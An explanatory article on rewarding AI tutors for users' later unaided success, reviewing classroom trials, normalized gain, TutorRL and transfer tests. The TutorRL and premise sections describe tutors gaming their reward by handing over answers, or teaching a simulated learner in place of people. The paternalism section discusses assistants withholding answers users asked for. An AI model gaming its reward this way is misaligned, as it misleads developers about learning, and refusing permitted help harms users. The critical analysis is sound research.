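# Rewarding AI assistants for what users can later do on their own

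## Solving a task with help and being able to solve it alone

AI assistants such as ChatGPT answer questions, write code and work through problems for users. Their developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, in which a program attempts a task, receives a numerical score, and changes so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. The score normally depends on the result of the attempt, such as whether the answer was correct or whether a person liked it. Some researchers have instead based the score on what the user can do afterwards without the assistant. Most of their experiments train AI tutors, though the same idea could apply to assistants in general.

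The goal is later independent success, meaning the user's success on a relevant task after the assistance has ended and without access to the assistant. Someone who needs a letter translated by noon probably doesn't want a language lesson. Independent success matters more to a student with an exam on Friday, or to anyone who has to check the assistant's work or manage when it is unavailable.

### How reinforcement learning trains an assistant

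Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. For a language model the situation is the text so far and the action is the choice of the next token (a word or a piece of one). Write x for the prompt, y for the complete response and θ for the model's adjustable numbers. The probability of the whole response is then the product of the probabilities of its T tokens:

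$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) \cdot \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$$

The model samples a response from this distribution, and a reward function R(x, y) turns the prompt and the response into a single number. Training tries to make the average of that number as high as possible, which *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) writes as

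$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,[R(x, y)]$$

with the average running over the training prompts and the model's own responses. The stretch of interaction that one reward covers is an episode. In the simplest case an episode is one prompt and one response; for a tutor it may be a whole conversation. The number itself can come from a verifier, such as a program that compares the final answer with the known one, or from a preference model, a second model that predicts which responses people would rate highly.

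A reward of 0.6 is hard to interpret on its own, since some prompts are easy and others are nearly hopeless. One common remedy is to compare several attempts at the same prompt. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) among many others, samples a group of responses and uses the group's average reward as the baseline. Response i, with reward r_i, gets an "advantage":

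$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

A positive advantage makes the response more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a version in which every token of the response gets the same advantage. *LamPO* (2026) notes that a response's reward enters the update only as its deviation from the group's mean.

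Suppose a model makes four attempts at helping someone total a column in a spreadsheet. Three end with the right total and earn a reward of 1, and the other earns 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of +0.58 and the failure has −1.73. Suppose also that the assistant pasted in the finished formula in one successful attempt and led the user to build it in another. Both attempts get +0.58. The reward R(x, y) has no term for what the user can do the next day, so the update can't depend on it.

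A reward for the finished task tends to favour handover, in which the assistant gives the solution, or so much of it that the learner has only trivial work left. Teaching probably succeeds less often, because a user who has to build the formula can get stuck or lose patience, and each such failure lowers the average reward for teaching. If the two styles succeeded equally often, the balance between them after training would be more or less a matter of chance.

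If users could tell at the end of a session how much they had learned, and rated the assistant accordingly, their ratings would help predict whether they could later do the task alone. But a user who misjudges how much they learned, or who only cares about the finished spreadsheet, will give the assistant a top rating for a formula they just pasted in.

### A recipe and a lesson

Performance during help is the user's success rate while the assistant is available. Ability after help is the user's success rate on a follow-up test, which is any test after the assisted session that measures whether the user can succeed alone. Many papers call this a post-test.

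Rewarding finished tasks and rewarding later independent success can favour different assistants. In an invented example, assistant A gives users exact steps to copy, while assistant B teaches them. Users finish 95% of their tasks with A's help and later complete 30% of similar tasks alone. With B's help they finish 80%, and later complete 60% of similar tasks alone. A reward for finishing the task averages 0.95 for A and 0.80 for B, so training moves towards A. A reward for later independent success averages 0.30 for A and 0.60 for B, so training moves towards B. An immediate rating also favours A if users mostly rate whether their problem went away.

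A designer can also combine the two measures. With weight w on later success and 1 − w on the finished task, A's lead over B is 0.15(1 − w) − 0.30w, which reaches zero at w = 1/3. For any larger w, B scores higher.

The obvious objection is that the user may never need to work alone, in which case A is simply better. That's correct as far as it goes. Counting one assisted task and n later unassisted ones, A yields 0.95 + 0.30n successes on average and B yields 0.80 + 0.60n. With n = 0, A wins; with even a single later task, B is ahead by 1.40 to 1.25. So the case for B rests on how often people really do face the task unaided, and on whether real assistants produce gaps anything like the invented ones. (The later figures also include whatever users could do before the session, which learning-gain formulas try to correct for.)

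### Evidence from a school

The most realistic test of the second point took place in a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) describes a trial in which nearly a thousand mathematics students received different kinds of help. About fifty classes took part in four 90-minute sessions, which covered roughly 15% of the semester's curriculum. In each session a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised on set problems, and then they sat an exam with books and laptops closed. Each exam problem was conceptually very similar to one of the practice problems. Both the practice and the exam counted towards the students' grades.

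The randomised arms differed only in the practice period. Control classes had their textbooks and notes. A second group of classes also had GPT Base, a plain chat interface to OpenAI's GPT-4 with a prompt to help solve the problem. The remaining classes had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with a much longer prompt. That prompt contained the correct solution, the teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints and never the full answer.

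The preprint of the trial, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports scores on a scale from 0 to 1. In practice, control students averaged 0.284, and the estimated gain was 0.137 for GPT Base and 0.361 for GPT Tutor. On the exam, control students averaged 0.321. GPT Base students scored 0.054 lower, and GPT Tutor students scored 0.004 lower, which is statistically indistinguishable from no difference. The published abstract gives these differences as percentages of the control average. In practice, GPT Base students did 48% better and GPT Tutor students 127% better, while on the exam GPT Base students did 17% worse. That 17% is only about five points out of a hundred. A simpler, preregistered comparison estimates the loss at 3.5 points, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 5.7.

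GPT Tutor, the arm with guardrails, is perhaps the more interesting one for reward design. A reward based on practice scores would have ranked GPT Tutor first by a wide margin, GPT Base second and the textbook last. On the exam, GPT Tutor and the textbook tied, and GPT Base came last. The guardrails seem to have prevented the harm seen with GPT Base, but the large gain in practice scores brought no measurable gain in what students could do alone. It is also unclear which guardrail was responsible, since GPT Tutor both withheld answers and had the correct solution in its prompt.

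That second difference matters because GPT Base was often wrong. When asked for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times, it was right 51% of the time. Bastani and colleagues tested whether students had simply learned its mistakes and found no evidence that they had. Students did worse in practice on problems where GPT Base made more logical errors, but those errors did not significantly lower their scores on the matching exam problems. In all four sessions, the two most common opening messages to GPT Base were a copy of the question and a request for the answer. These findings fit the researchers' interpretation that students used GPT Base as a crutch better than the explanation that it taught them badly.

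The trial also bears on immediate ratings. After each exam, students rated how much they had learned, how well they had done and how useful the practice had been. GPT Base students did not report learning less or doing worse than the control group, although they had done worse. GPT Tutor students believed they had done better, although they hadn't. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's own publication, reports that high achievers were over-optimistic too. Students made these judgements after the unaided exam, when they had more evidence than a user who clicks a thumbs-up at the end of a chat. The ratings had some value, since students found practice with GPT Tutor more useful than practice with GPT Base, which matches the exam order of those two, but they did not reflect that GPT Base was worse than a textbook.

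### Ten minutes with an accurate assistant

Because GPT-4 made errors, it is somewhat unclear what an accurate assistant would do. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) removed most of this doubt by giving the model, GPT-5, the solution to every fraction problem in advance. They recruited 1,222 people in the United States through an online platform for three randomised experiments of 10 to 15 minutes each. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, with or without the assistant in a sidebar, and were then given three more to do alone. They could skip any problem. The second experiment added a pretest, and the third used reading-comprehension questions.

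| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone (AI group / control) | Skipped (AI group / control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, with pretest | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The 17-point gap in the top row is probably too large. The researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but weak participants in the AI group could reach three by copying from the assistant. Exclusions removed 43 of 163 control participants and only 6 of 191 in the AI group, so the control group lost more of its weakest members. In the experiment that screened participants with a pretest instead, the gap was six points (P = 0.019), which is small but the better estimate for fractions. That experiment found no significant difference in skipping.

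Some of the loss in solve rates may also come from people giving up on problems they could have solved. A skipped problem counts as unsolved, and in all three experiments the gap in skipping is about half the size of the gap in solving. Pay did not depend on correct answers, so people lost no money by giving up. In the Turkish school, however, the exam counted towards grades and a gap still appeared. One of the three fraction test problems was an exact repeat of a practice problem, which makes the test narrow.

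How people used the assistant seems to matter a good deal. In the fraction experiment with the pretest, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used it to get answers. They solved 65% of the test problems, against 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarification and 77% for the control group. Pretest scores did not differ significantly between these groups. But people chose how to use the assistant, and Liu and colleagues do not call the pattern causal. People who go straight for the answer may differ in ways that a pretest of three easy fraction problems can't detect.

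### Predicting ability from assisted scores

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) used logic puzzles to test whether people's performance with help predicts how they do alone. Participants had to put six objects in order from five clues. The analysis covers 124 people, all with at least an undergraduate degree. They solved puzzles alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes under one of three randomly assigned conditions, then alone again. One condition offered no help. In the other two, participants could have a simulated assistant that was always right reveal the position of one object, in exchange for a small fraction of a point in one condition and a larger fraction in the other.

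The researchers then predicted each person's final unaided speed, in correctly placed objects per minute, from their speed in the middle phase. On average, the predictions were 0.22 too high for people who had used the help and 0.15 too low for people who hadn't. These errors are modest relative to final speeds of between three and four objects per minute, but they suggest that a reward for assisted performance would overestimate how well people who used help can do alone.

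The evidence that the help *caused* people to learn less is weaker. Participants who asked for help later managed 3.42 objects per minute, compared with 3.86 for those who never asked, but some of the second group could have asked and didn't, perhaps because they were good at puzzles. The randomised comparison is more reliable. All three groups improved, by 1.95 objects per minute without help, 1.66 with expensive help and 1.32 with cheap help. The difference between no help and cheap help is significant only on a lenient one-sided test at the 10% level. Final accuracy was the same in all three conditions, but the cheap-help group took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group without help.

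Wu and colleagues also found that, after adjusting for initial ability, the number of requests did not predict improvement, but the share of time people spent reasoning before they asked did, though only just (coefficient 0.125, 95% interval 0.002 to 0.246). This is again a correlation, but it suggests that an assistant could be available and even popular without doing damage if its users think first.

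All three teams tested people within minutes of the help. Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the deficit lasts for hours or days, or whether it grows or fades with daily use. The ranking of two teaching methods can also reverse between an early test and a late one. The tasks were school mathematics, short reading passages and puzzles, whereas learning to program or to run a laboratory takes months. None of the studies trained a model on any reward. Their arms differed in the prompt, the price of help or access to it, so none tested a tutor that had learned from its users' later results.

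## What a reward for later independent success pays for

A reward for later independent success begins with a follow-up test, which estimates p_after, the user's chance of solving a relevant problem once the assistant has gone. A developer can pay the assistant for that number as it stands. The developer can also subtract p_before, the user's chance before the session, or p_without, the chance the same user would have had at the later test if the assistant had never been there:

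$$R_{\text{raw}} = p_{\text{after}} \qquad R_{\text{gain}} = p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}} \qquad R_{\text{added}} = p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{without}}$$

Suppose a user solves 25% of problems of some kind before a session with the assistant and 50% the day after, but would have solved 45% after an hour with a textbook instead. Raw later success is 50%, the gain is 25 percentage points, and the added success over the textbook is 5 percentage points. A developer who credits the assistant with the full 50% overstates its contribution tenfold.

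### Normalized gain

A user who starts at 25% has plenty of room to improve, while one who starts at 90% can't rise by more than ten points. A common correction divides the gain by the room left:

$$g = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

For the user above, g is 0.25/0.75, or one third. A user who goes from 0.70 to 0.80 also has a g of one third, with a gain of ten points. Hake's *Interactive-engagement vs traditional methods* (1998) applied the measure to the average scores of 62 introductory physics courses, with 6,542 students in total, to compare classes that started from very different levels.

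In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) use normalized gain directly as a tutor's reward. They train the tutor on a simulated learner, a language model that stands in for a student. The learner attempts a test problem 16 times before any tutoring, and p_before is the share it gets right. After the dialogue, it makes another 16 attempts at the same problem, which the tutor never sees. Because p_before is measured before the dialogue, the tutor can't raise its reward by lowering the learner's initial score.

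The formula can give very large penalties when scores fall. A drop from 0.90 to 0.60 gives −3, although the largest possible gain is +1, so one unlucky session with a strong learner could outweigh several good ones. For losses, Macina and colleagues use the plain difference, which is −0.30 here.

Normalized gain also rewards the same improvement more when a user starts with a higher score. One extra percentage point adds 0.013 for a user who starts at 25% and 0.10 for one who starts at 90%. That may be fair if the last points are the hardest to gain, but evidence from physics teaching is mixed on whether the measure is biased. *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains* (Nissen, Talbot and colleagues, 2016) examined test scores from 4,551 students in 89 courses and concluded that normalized gain favours groups with high first scores. *Normalized gain* (McKagan, Sayre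 and Madsen, 2016) cites a later meta-analysis that found no correlation between normalized gain and first scores. If the bias is real, training on normalized gain would favour styles of help that suit people who already do well.

### What each version credits by mistake

Rewarding an assistant for the user's raw success rate on later problems gives it credit for ability the user already had. If a user could already solve 90% of the problems and learned nothing, the assistant still receives a reward of 0.90.

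Subtracting the earlier score removes this, but leaves in the effects of everything else that happened between the two tests. The user may have practised, gone to a class or asked a friend. People also tend to look for help when they are doing unusually badly, so their scores would often recover somewhat anyway. In the logic-puzzle study by Wu and colleagues, people who had no help still improved with practice. With simulated learners, Macina and colleagues found that two tutors that gave away the solution in 83% and 93% of dialogues still produced gains of 0.13 and 0.14, compared with 0.19 to 0.29 for competent tutors. They attribute much of the gain to the learner's own attempts.

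Ideally, a developer would measure added success directly, but nobody can observe the same user both with and without the assistant. The developer has to estimate it from a comparison group, preferably one chosen at random. Added success also depends on what users would have used instead. An assistant that adds a lot compared with no help may add nothing compared with a good textbook. If people in the comparison group use a different chatbot at home, the estimate measures the difference between two assistants.

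The choice between the three versions affects the direction of training less than one might expect. If the assistant tries several responses to the same user, subtracting a number it can't influence, such as that user's earlier score, lowers the reward for every response equally and leaves their order unchanged. With GRPO, the algorithm described earlier, even the division by room for improvement cancels out if every attempt in a group starts from the same learner, all of them produce gains and the reward has no other terms. Developers can give every attempt the same starting point with simulated learners, which they can restart at will. With real people, each session has a different user, and the subtraction is useful mainly because it reduces noise.

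But training of this kind only compares the assistant's possible behaviours with one another. Even the best of them may leave users no better off than they would be without an assistant, so a developer has to measure added success to know whether the assistant helps.

### A study with a no-AI group

Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, show how a comparison group can change a study's conclusion. They recruited adults in the United Kingdom online and analysed data from 704 of them. Participants practised ten fraction problems, saw the correct solution after each one, and then took a six-problem test alone, with new numbers but the same operations. Four of the five randomly assigned groups had an assistant that offered guidance by default and gave the full answer only when explicitly asked.

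Two of those groups received metacognitive feedback, meaning feedback that helps people monitor their own thinking. After each problem, a short message described how the participant had used the assistant, explained what that meant for their practice, and suggested something to notice next time. Two groups, one of which also got the feedback, earned points for correct answers. They got ten points if they had used no help or only guidance, five if the assistant had given an intermediate result, and one if it had given the full answer. The points had no cash value.

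| Group | People | Practice score | Unaided test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 146 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Assistant only | 137 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Assistant with feedback | 144 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Assistant with points scheme | 138 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Assistant with both | 139 | 0.78 | 0.64 |

Among people who had the assistant, those who got feedback scored five to six points higher on the test than those who didn't, and their odds of solving a test problem were about 1.5 times as high. The preregistered one-sided test gives P = 0.030, though the two-sided 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.98 to 2.33, which just includes 1 (no effect). A reward for raw later success would therefore have favoured the feedback, probably rightly.

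People who used the assistant with feedback scored 0.02 higher than people with no assistant, who scored 0.65 (first row). That difference is well within chance (its standard error is roughly 0.036), and Maier and colleagues describe the feedback group as close to the no-AI control. So the feedback seems to have made a better assistant, but there is no good evidence that this assistant teaches fractions better than practising alone. The study didn't test people on fractions before practice, so it can't measure how much they improved, but random assignment still makes the comparison with the control group fair.

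The plain assistant also did no significant harm, unlike the one in the fraction experiments by Liu and colleagues. Maier and colleagues suggest that having to ask for the full answer may have discouraged people from getting it, since only 39% of the assistant-only group ever asked.

The points scheme shows the risk of rewarding something that tends to accompany learning rather than learning itself. People under the scheme consulted the assistant on about a quarter fewer problems than the assistant-only group but did no better on the test. The scheme rewarded users, not the assistant, but rewarding an assistant in this way probably carries the same risk.

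A comparison group also helps to interpret correlations. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) links thinking aloud to the assistant with better unaided performance later. That could mean people who think aloud gain from the assistant, or people who stay silent lose from it. Comparing them with a group that had no AI suggested that those who thought aloud most had gained.

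### The argument in four premises

The case for training an assistant on later independent success rests on four premises:

1. The test samples the ability that matters.
2. The score can rise only through the user's own ability.
3. Training can tell which help caused the result.
4. The developer can get enough tests, from people or from faithful stand-ins.

If all four hold, training makes the assistant more likely to give help that builds the relevant ability, and its users should do better alone than users of the assistant before training. They may still do no better than people who had no assistant, as the fraction study illustrates. The assistant may also keep giving answers, because a worked solution earns the same reward as an hour of hints when both would leave a user equally able.

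Premise 1 can fail even when the test is an unaided exam. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, studied 10,534 students at the United States Air Force Academy, which assigns students to professors at random and gives everyone in a course the same exam. Professors saw the exam in advance. When a professor raised scores in introductory calculus the most, that professor's students tended to do worse in the more advanced courses that followed. Both scores measured what students could do without the professor, but only the later ones showed whether the teaching had lasted. An assistant rewarded for results on a test that doesn't show whether learning lasts could similarly learn to coach people for that test.

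If premise 2 fails, the score rises without a gain in ability. This happens if the user secretly asks another chatbot during the test, or if the answer is still on their screen, which is why some designs hide the assistant's words. The assistant may also learn less obvious ways to raise the score during training.

Premise 3 concerns causes. Say a user passes a test on Friday after ten exchanges with the assistant, a lesson at school and an evening of practice. If only one exchange contained a useful hint, crediting all ten equally also rewards nine useless remarks. Over enough sessions the credit for useless remarks should average out, so the assistant will usually just learn more slowly. The error can be worse if a developer trains on stored conversations. If the assistant gave brisk explanations mostly to strong users, brisk explanations will look effective whether or not they are.

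Premise 4 fails if there are too few tests to separate good help from luck. Maier and colleagues had over 140 people in each of the two relevant groups and still couldn't tell 0.67 from 0.65. Simulated learners can supply far more tests, but they have to respond to teaching roughly as people do. *StudentSim* (2026) notes that when a general-purpose language model plays the student, the reward is only as well grounded as the model's ability to stay in role. A tutor trained this way may become very good at teaching the model rather than people.

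The most serious of these failures are an irrelevant test, a score that can rise without learning, and a simulated learner that doesn't behave like a real one. With any of them, more training can make the assistant worse while its reward goes up. Blurred credit and scarce data mostly waste effort, and a developer would at least notice that the reward had stopped rising.

### Empowerment and satisfaction

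Some researchers want to reward assistants for human empowerment, which sounds like the same idea. In this literature, empowerment is the amount of influence a person's actions can have over what happens next. In the standard definition it is the channel capacity between a sequence of actions a and the resulting state s′, starting from state s:

$$\max_{p(a \mid s)} I(a;\, s' \mid s)$$

Here I is mutual information, which measures in bits how much an observer learns about the result from the action. A person facing four doors to four different rooms has two bits of empowerment. If all four doors open onto the same room, the person has none. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) extends this approach to populations, with an objective that combines people's power fairly across individuals and over time. The assistant doesn't need to form beliefs about anyone's goals.

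*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies empowerment to a coding assistant. When a programmer types predictable code, each keystroke carries little information about where the program is going, so writing it gives the programmer little influence. The researchers use a language model to estimate how predictable each stretch of code is. They train the assistant to write the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold, then stop and leave the next real decision to the programmer.

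They tested this on 18 people. Each attempted a Python problem alone for 25 minutes, then spent 15 minutes with each of two assistants in random order. One was the empowerment assistant, and the other was the same base model without the extra training, limited to short suggestions. Of the participants, 78% chose the empowerment assistant as the one they would most enjoy using (P = 0.015). People accepted 8.08% of its suggestions and 6.18% of the other's, and deleted less of the code they had accepted from it. Because the unaided attempt came first, the study can't show whether anyone programmed better alone afterwards.

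Empowerment and ability don't always go together. An assistant that types all the routine code gives a programmer more control over the program, but it may also leave a beginner unable to write a loop. A skilled cook in an empty kitchen has plenty of ability but very little empowerment. A practical advantage of empowerment is that measuring it doesn't require testing users.

User satisfaction is even less closely tied to later independent success. At the Air Force Academy, student evaluations were higher for professors who raised scores in the current course and lower for those who improved results in later courses. One calculus professor ranked last for later achievement but sixth best in the evaluations. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* has a similar result for AI. After working alone, people who had earlier used the assistant rated their own success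 higher than the group without AI did, although their scores showed no reliable advantage. A developer can still learn things from ratings that a follow-up test doesn't measure, such as whether the assistant was patient or insulting. Macina and colleagues note that their reward gives a tutor no incentive to encourage the student, and their largest tutor rarely did.

### When independence is the wrong goal

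In the earlier example with assistants A and B, the user is better off with A if they expect to do the task alone fewer than 0.5 times later. That calculation ignores the extra time B takes, so a user in a hurry has even more reason to prefer A. Maier and colleagues base their design advice on what the user wants from the session. They think a complete answer directly serves a user who needs an email or a tax return, while a learner should get guidance first and the full solution on request.

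Other people have time to learn but don't want to. A restaurant owner who needs a spreadsheet to balance may have no interest in formulas. A reward that counts the owner's later test score would push the assistant towards teaching them anyway, even though the owner never asked to learn.

A user who will always have the tool is a harder case. Handing work to a tool isn't harmful in itself, and it can free attention for something more important. Testing such a user without the assistant measures the wrong thing. A better test would leave the assistant available and check whether the user can spot its mistakes. But the user may not always have it. Maier and colleagues cite Budzyń and colleagues (2025), who found that after months of working with AI, experienced doctors detected fewer growths in colonoscopies done without it. That study was observational, so other changes may explain some of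 the drop. Still, spotting an assistant's mistakes may take much of the skill that people lose by relying on it.

Withholding help can do harm. A parent who asks whether a child has swallowed a dangerous dose of medicine needs the answer immediately. A reward based only on later tests doesn't measure what happens to the child, so the developer needs a separate rule that urgent help comes first. In milder cases, Maier and colleagues cite evidence that withholding answers can demotivate weaker students and even make them more dependent on the system, though the reward is meant to make them more independent.

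These cases raise the objection of paternalism. Adults are entitled to decide what is worth learning. If an assistant withholds an answer it could easily give because its developer thinks the user should practise, it replaces the user's judgement with the developer's. It makes little difference that the user would later be glad of the skill, since people may reasonably refuse things that would be good for them.

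A developer could apply the reward only to users who choose it. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude already have optional learning modes, and later independent success could count only in sessions where the user has turned one on. This is a better reply than saying that existing assistants embody a judgement too. Liu and colleagues do describe them as optimised for instant, complete answers, which suits some users and not others, but giving people what they ask for is a much smaller imposition than refusing it.

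This answers most of the objection, but volunteers are probably keener than other users. *LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It* (2025) describes a trial in which people learning to tutor could request a model's comments on their answers. Because they chose whether to ask, it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the comments and how much from the kind of person who asks for them. To measure added success fairly, a developer would have to randomise among people who had opted in.

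The people with the most to gain may be the least likely to opt in. In the fraction study, participants who were less confident in their ability, or who enjoyed effortful thinking less, asked for full answers more often and did worse on the test. Feedback may reach some of them without taking anything away, since the assistant in that study still gave the full answer to anyone who asked. Maier and colleagues argue that general-purpose assistants could offer feedback by default, which is much harder to call paternalistic than withholding answers.

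## Testing users on changed versions of the task

The first premise of the argument is that the follow-up test measures the ability that matters. The easiest test to make repeats the same problem, but it measures little of that ability, because someone who has just read that the answer is 8 can write down 8 without knowing why. An assistant rewarded on this test can do very well by stating the answer, so the designer is again rewarding it for handing over answers.

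### A retest with a penalty for telling

*From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues, 2025) trained a tutor on this kind of retest and added a penalty for giving the answer away. Later work calls the method TutorRL. The tutor began as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open language model, and a second small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, played the learner. For each mathematics problem, the two models had eight separate conversations of up to 16 turns. After each conversation, the learner attempted the same problem several times with all the tutor's messages still in view. The share of correct attempts is r_sol.

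A third model then judged the whole conversation, checking whether the tutor had leaked the answer and whether it had helped in the way a good teacher would. The score r_ped is 1 if every verdict is favourable and 0 otherwise. The reward combines the two scores:

$$r = r_{\text{sol}} + (r_{\text{ped}} - 1)\,\lambda$$

A conversation that the judge rejects therefore loses λ. Suppose that telling the answer always produces a correct retest and that the judge always notices. Telling then earns a reward of 1 − λ, while teaching earns p, the learner's chance of success after being taught. Teaching earns a higher reward only if λ is larger than 1 − p. That means λ must exceed 0.2 on an easy problem, where p is 0.8, and 0.8 on a hard one, where p is 0.2. With a λ of 0.5, telling still earns more on the hard problems, where learners probably need teaching most.

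Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained tutors with several values of λ and tested them on 500 new problems, using a different model as the judge.

| Penalty λ | Rise in learner's success (points) | Conversations where the tutor gave the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
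| 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

With no penalty, training roughly tripled the rate at which the tutor gave solutions away. With larger penalties, the tutor generally gave solutions away less often and success rose less, but the middle rows are out of order, so small differences between them probably mean little. The retest also helped. In a stricter version of the reward, where every rejected conversation scored a flat −λ, learners improved by 12.6 points. Removing the retest from that version and training on the judge's verdicts alone reduced the improvement to 7.6 points.

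Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues describe the pattern as a trade-off between student success and good teaching. The size of this trade-off is unclear because the 36.2 points include learners who copied an answer they could still see. The tutor with the largest penalty may have taught its learners more than the tutor with none, and a retest on the same problem can't show whether it did. The researchers note that a proper measure of learning would be a delayed test of transfer, and that they hadn't tried their tutors on real students.

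The penalty also depends on what the judge counts as telling. Tutors with a low penalty sometimes left the learner a fragment such as "2+3=?", which effectively tells them the answer. Macina and colleagues use a broader definition of handover that includes naming the key method before the learner has attempted anything. That may be partly why TutorRL, one of the two answer-giving tutors in their comparison, scores worse by their count than most of the tutors in the table above, though the conversations also differed.

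### How to make a variant

Another remedy is to change the test so that knowing the old answer is useless. A near-transfer variant keeps the solution structure of the practised problem and changes the numbers or the story. Macina and colleagues produced theirs in four steps:

1. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, rewrites the problem so that the new answer has a similar form. If the old answer was a whole number, the new one should be too.
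2. The same model solves the variant in a fresh session, without seeing the intended answer. If the two answers disagree, it writes another variant, up to three times.
3. The simulated learner makes its 16 attempts before tutoring on the original as well as on the variant, which gives its prior success on each.
4. The researchers reject the variant if the learner already solves more than 75% of attempts, or if its success on the two problems differs by more than 0.375 (six attempts out of 16).

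Acceptable variants were found for 9,876 of the 10,000 training problems and 494 of the 500 test problems. For the rest, the original problem also served as the test. The final dataset excludes pairs that the learner never solved or almost always solved, leaving 8,238 training pairs and 433 test pairs. In the training pairs, the learner's average prior success was 0.289 on the originals and 0.280 on the variants.

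Having Gemini solve the variant without seeing the answer key helps catch wrong keys, which would penalise learners for correct answers. A separate model would provide a stronger check, since Gemini could make the same mistake twice. Nor does solving the variant show that it needs the same method as the original. The difficulty limits help with this indirectly, but they are loose. If a learner's true success rate is 30%, an estimate from 16 tries has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, and the limits would accept an original with 50% success paired with a variant at 20%. The loose limits matter less for training because the reward is the learner's gain over its prior success on the variant itself.

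Changing the numbers in the problem makes a large difference to measured learning. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the tutor, the simulated learner's normalized gain was 0.41 on the practised problem and 0.21 on the variant. Both tests hid the tutor's words, but the learner could still see its own words, which may well have included the answer to the practised problem.

### A rule that passes without understanding

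One of the published pairs shows what a near-transfer variant can miss. The practised problem says that m is a root of x² − 2x − 7 = 0 and asks for m² − 2m + 1. Since m² − 2m equals 7, the answer is 8. The variant says that r is a root of x² − 5x − 4 = 0 and asks for r² − 5r + 10. The same step shows that r² − 5r equals 4, so the answer is 14.

A learner could get both right with the rule "add the two constants and ignore the minus sign", which gives 7 + 1 = 8 and 4 + 10 = 14. The rule fails if the question asks for 2m² − 4m + 1. The correct answer is twice 7 plus 1, or 15, but the rule still gives 8. A learner who understands why m² − 2m can be replaced by 7 needs only one more step.

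Another pair asks for the sum of the prime factors of 85,085 and then of 34,034. The answers are 53 and 50, so remembering the first doesn't help directly. But the numbers share four of their five prime factors, since they are 5 × 17,017 and 2 × 17,017. A learner whose notes list the factors of the first number as 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17 only has to replace the 5 with a 2.

Choosing better numbers would reveal some of these shortcuts. If the variant had used x² − 5x + 4 = 0, the correct answer would have been 6, while the rule would still have given 14. But a designer can't anticipate every shortcut, so some variants should also change the structure of the task.

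Suppose one tutor teaches the rule, and its learners solve 95% of near-transfer variants but only 10% of variants with a changed structure. Another tutor teaches the reason behind the rule, and its learners solve 85% and 60%. On a test with only near-transfer variants, the first tutor's learners score higher, 95% to 85%. If half the variants change the structure, the second tutor's learners score higher, 72.5% to 52.5%.

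Problems with a changed structure tend to be harder, so a limit on the difference in difficulty would exclude many of them. The designer could relax that limit and rely on the learner's measured prior success. Some learners must still be able to solve the variant, because if none ever does, every conversation gets the same reward and there are no differences to train on. Adding a single step, as in 2m² − 4m + 1, seems about right.

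### Near and far transfer

Far transfer is success on problems whose structure or setting differs from what the learner practised. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, argue that researchers debated for a century whether it occurs and made little progress because they were comparing different things. They propose nine dimensions along which a test can be near or far, three for what the person carries over and six for the context. The examples below involve a hypothetical user who has just had help with a bug in a Python program.

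| Dimension | Nearer test | Farther test |
|---|---|---|
| Learned skill | Repeat a specific fix | Apply a general way of locating faults |
| Performance change | Make the fix faster | Choose a better approach |
| Memory demands | Use a method someone has named | Notice unprompted that the method applies |
| Knowledge domain | Another Python program | A faulty spreadsheet |
| Physical context | The same classroom | An office |
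| Temporal context | Minutes later | Months later |
| Functional context | Another exercise | Paid work |
| Social context | Alone, as before | In a team |
| Modality | Typing | Explaining the fault aloud |

The variants above count as near transfer on almost every row. The learner meets them straight after the conversation, in the same subject and chat format. The test prompt also says that the new problem checks whether the learner can apply what it just learned, so the learner doesn't have to notice that the method is relevant. Noticing this can be the hard part for people. According to *Transfer*, a review for biology and the life sciences, students often know a concept but don't realise that it applies in a new context. Others see that it is relevant but still struggle to use it.

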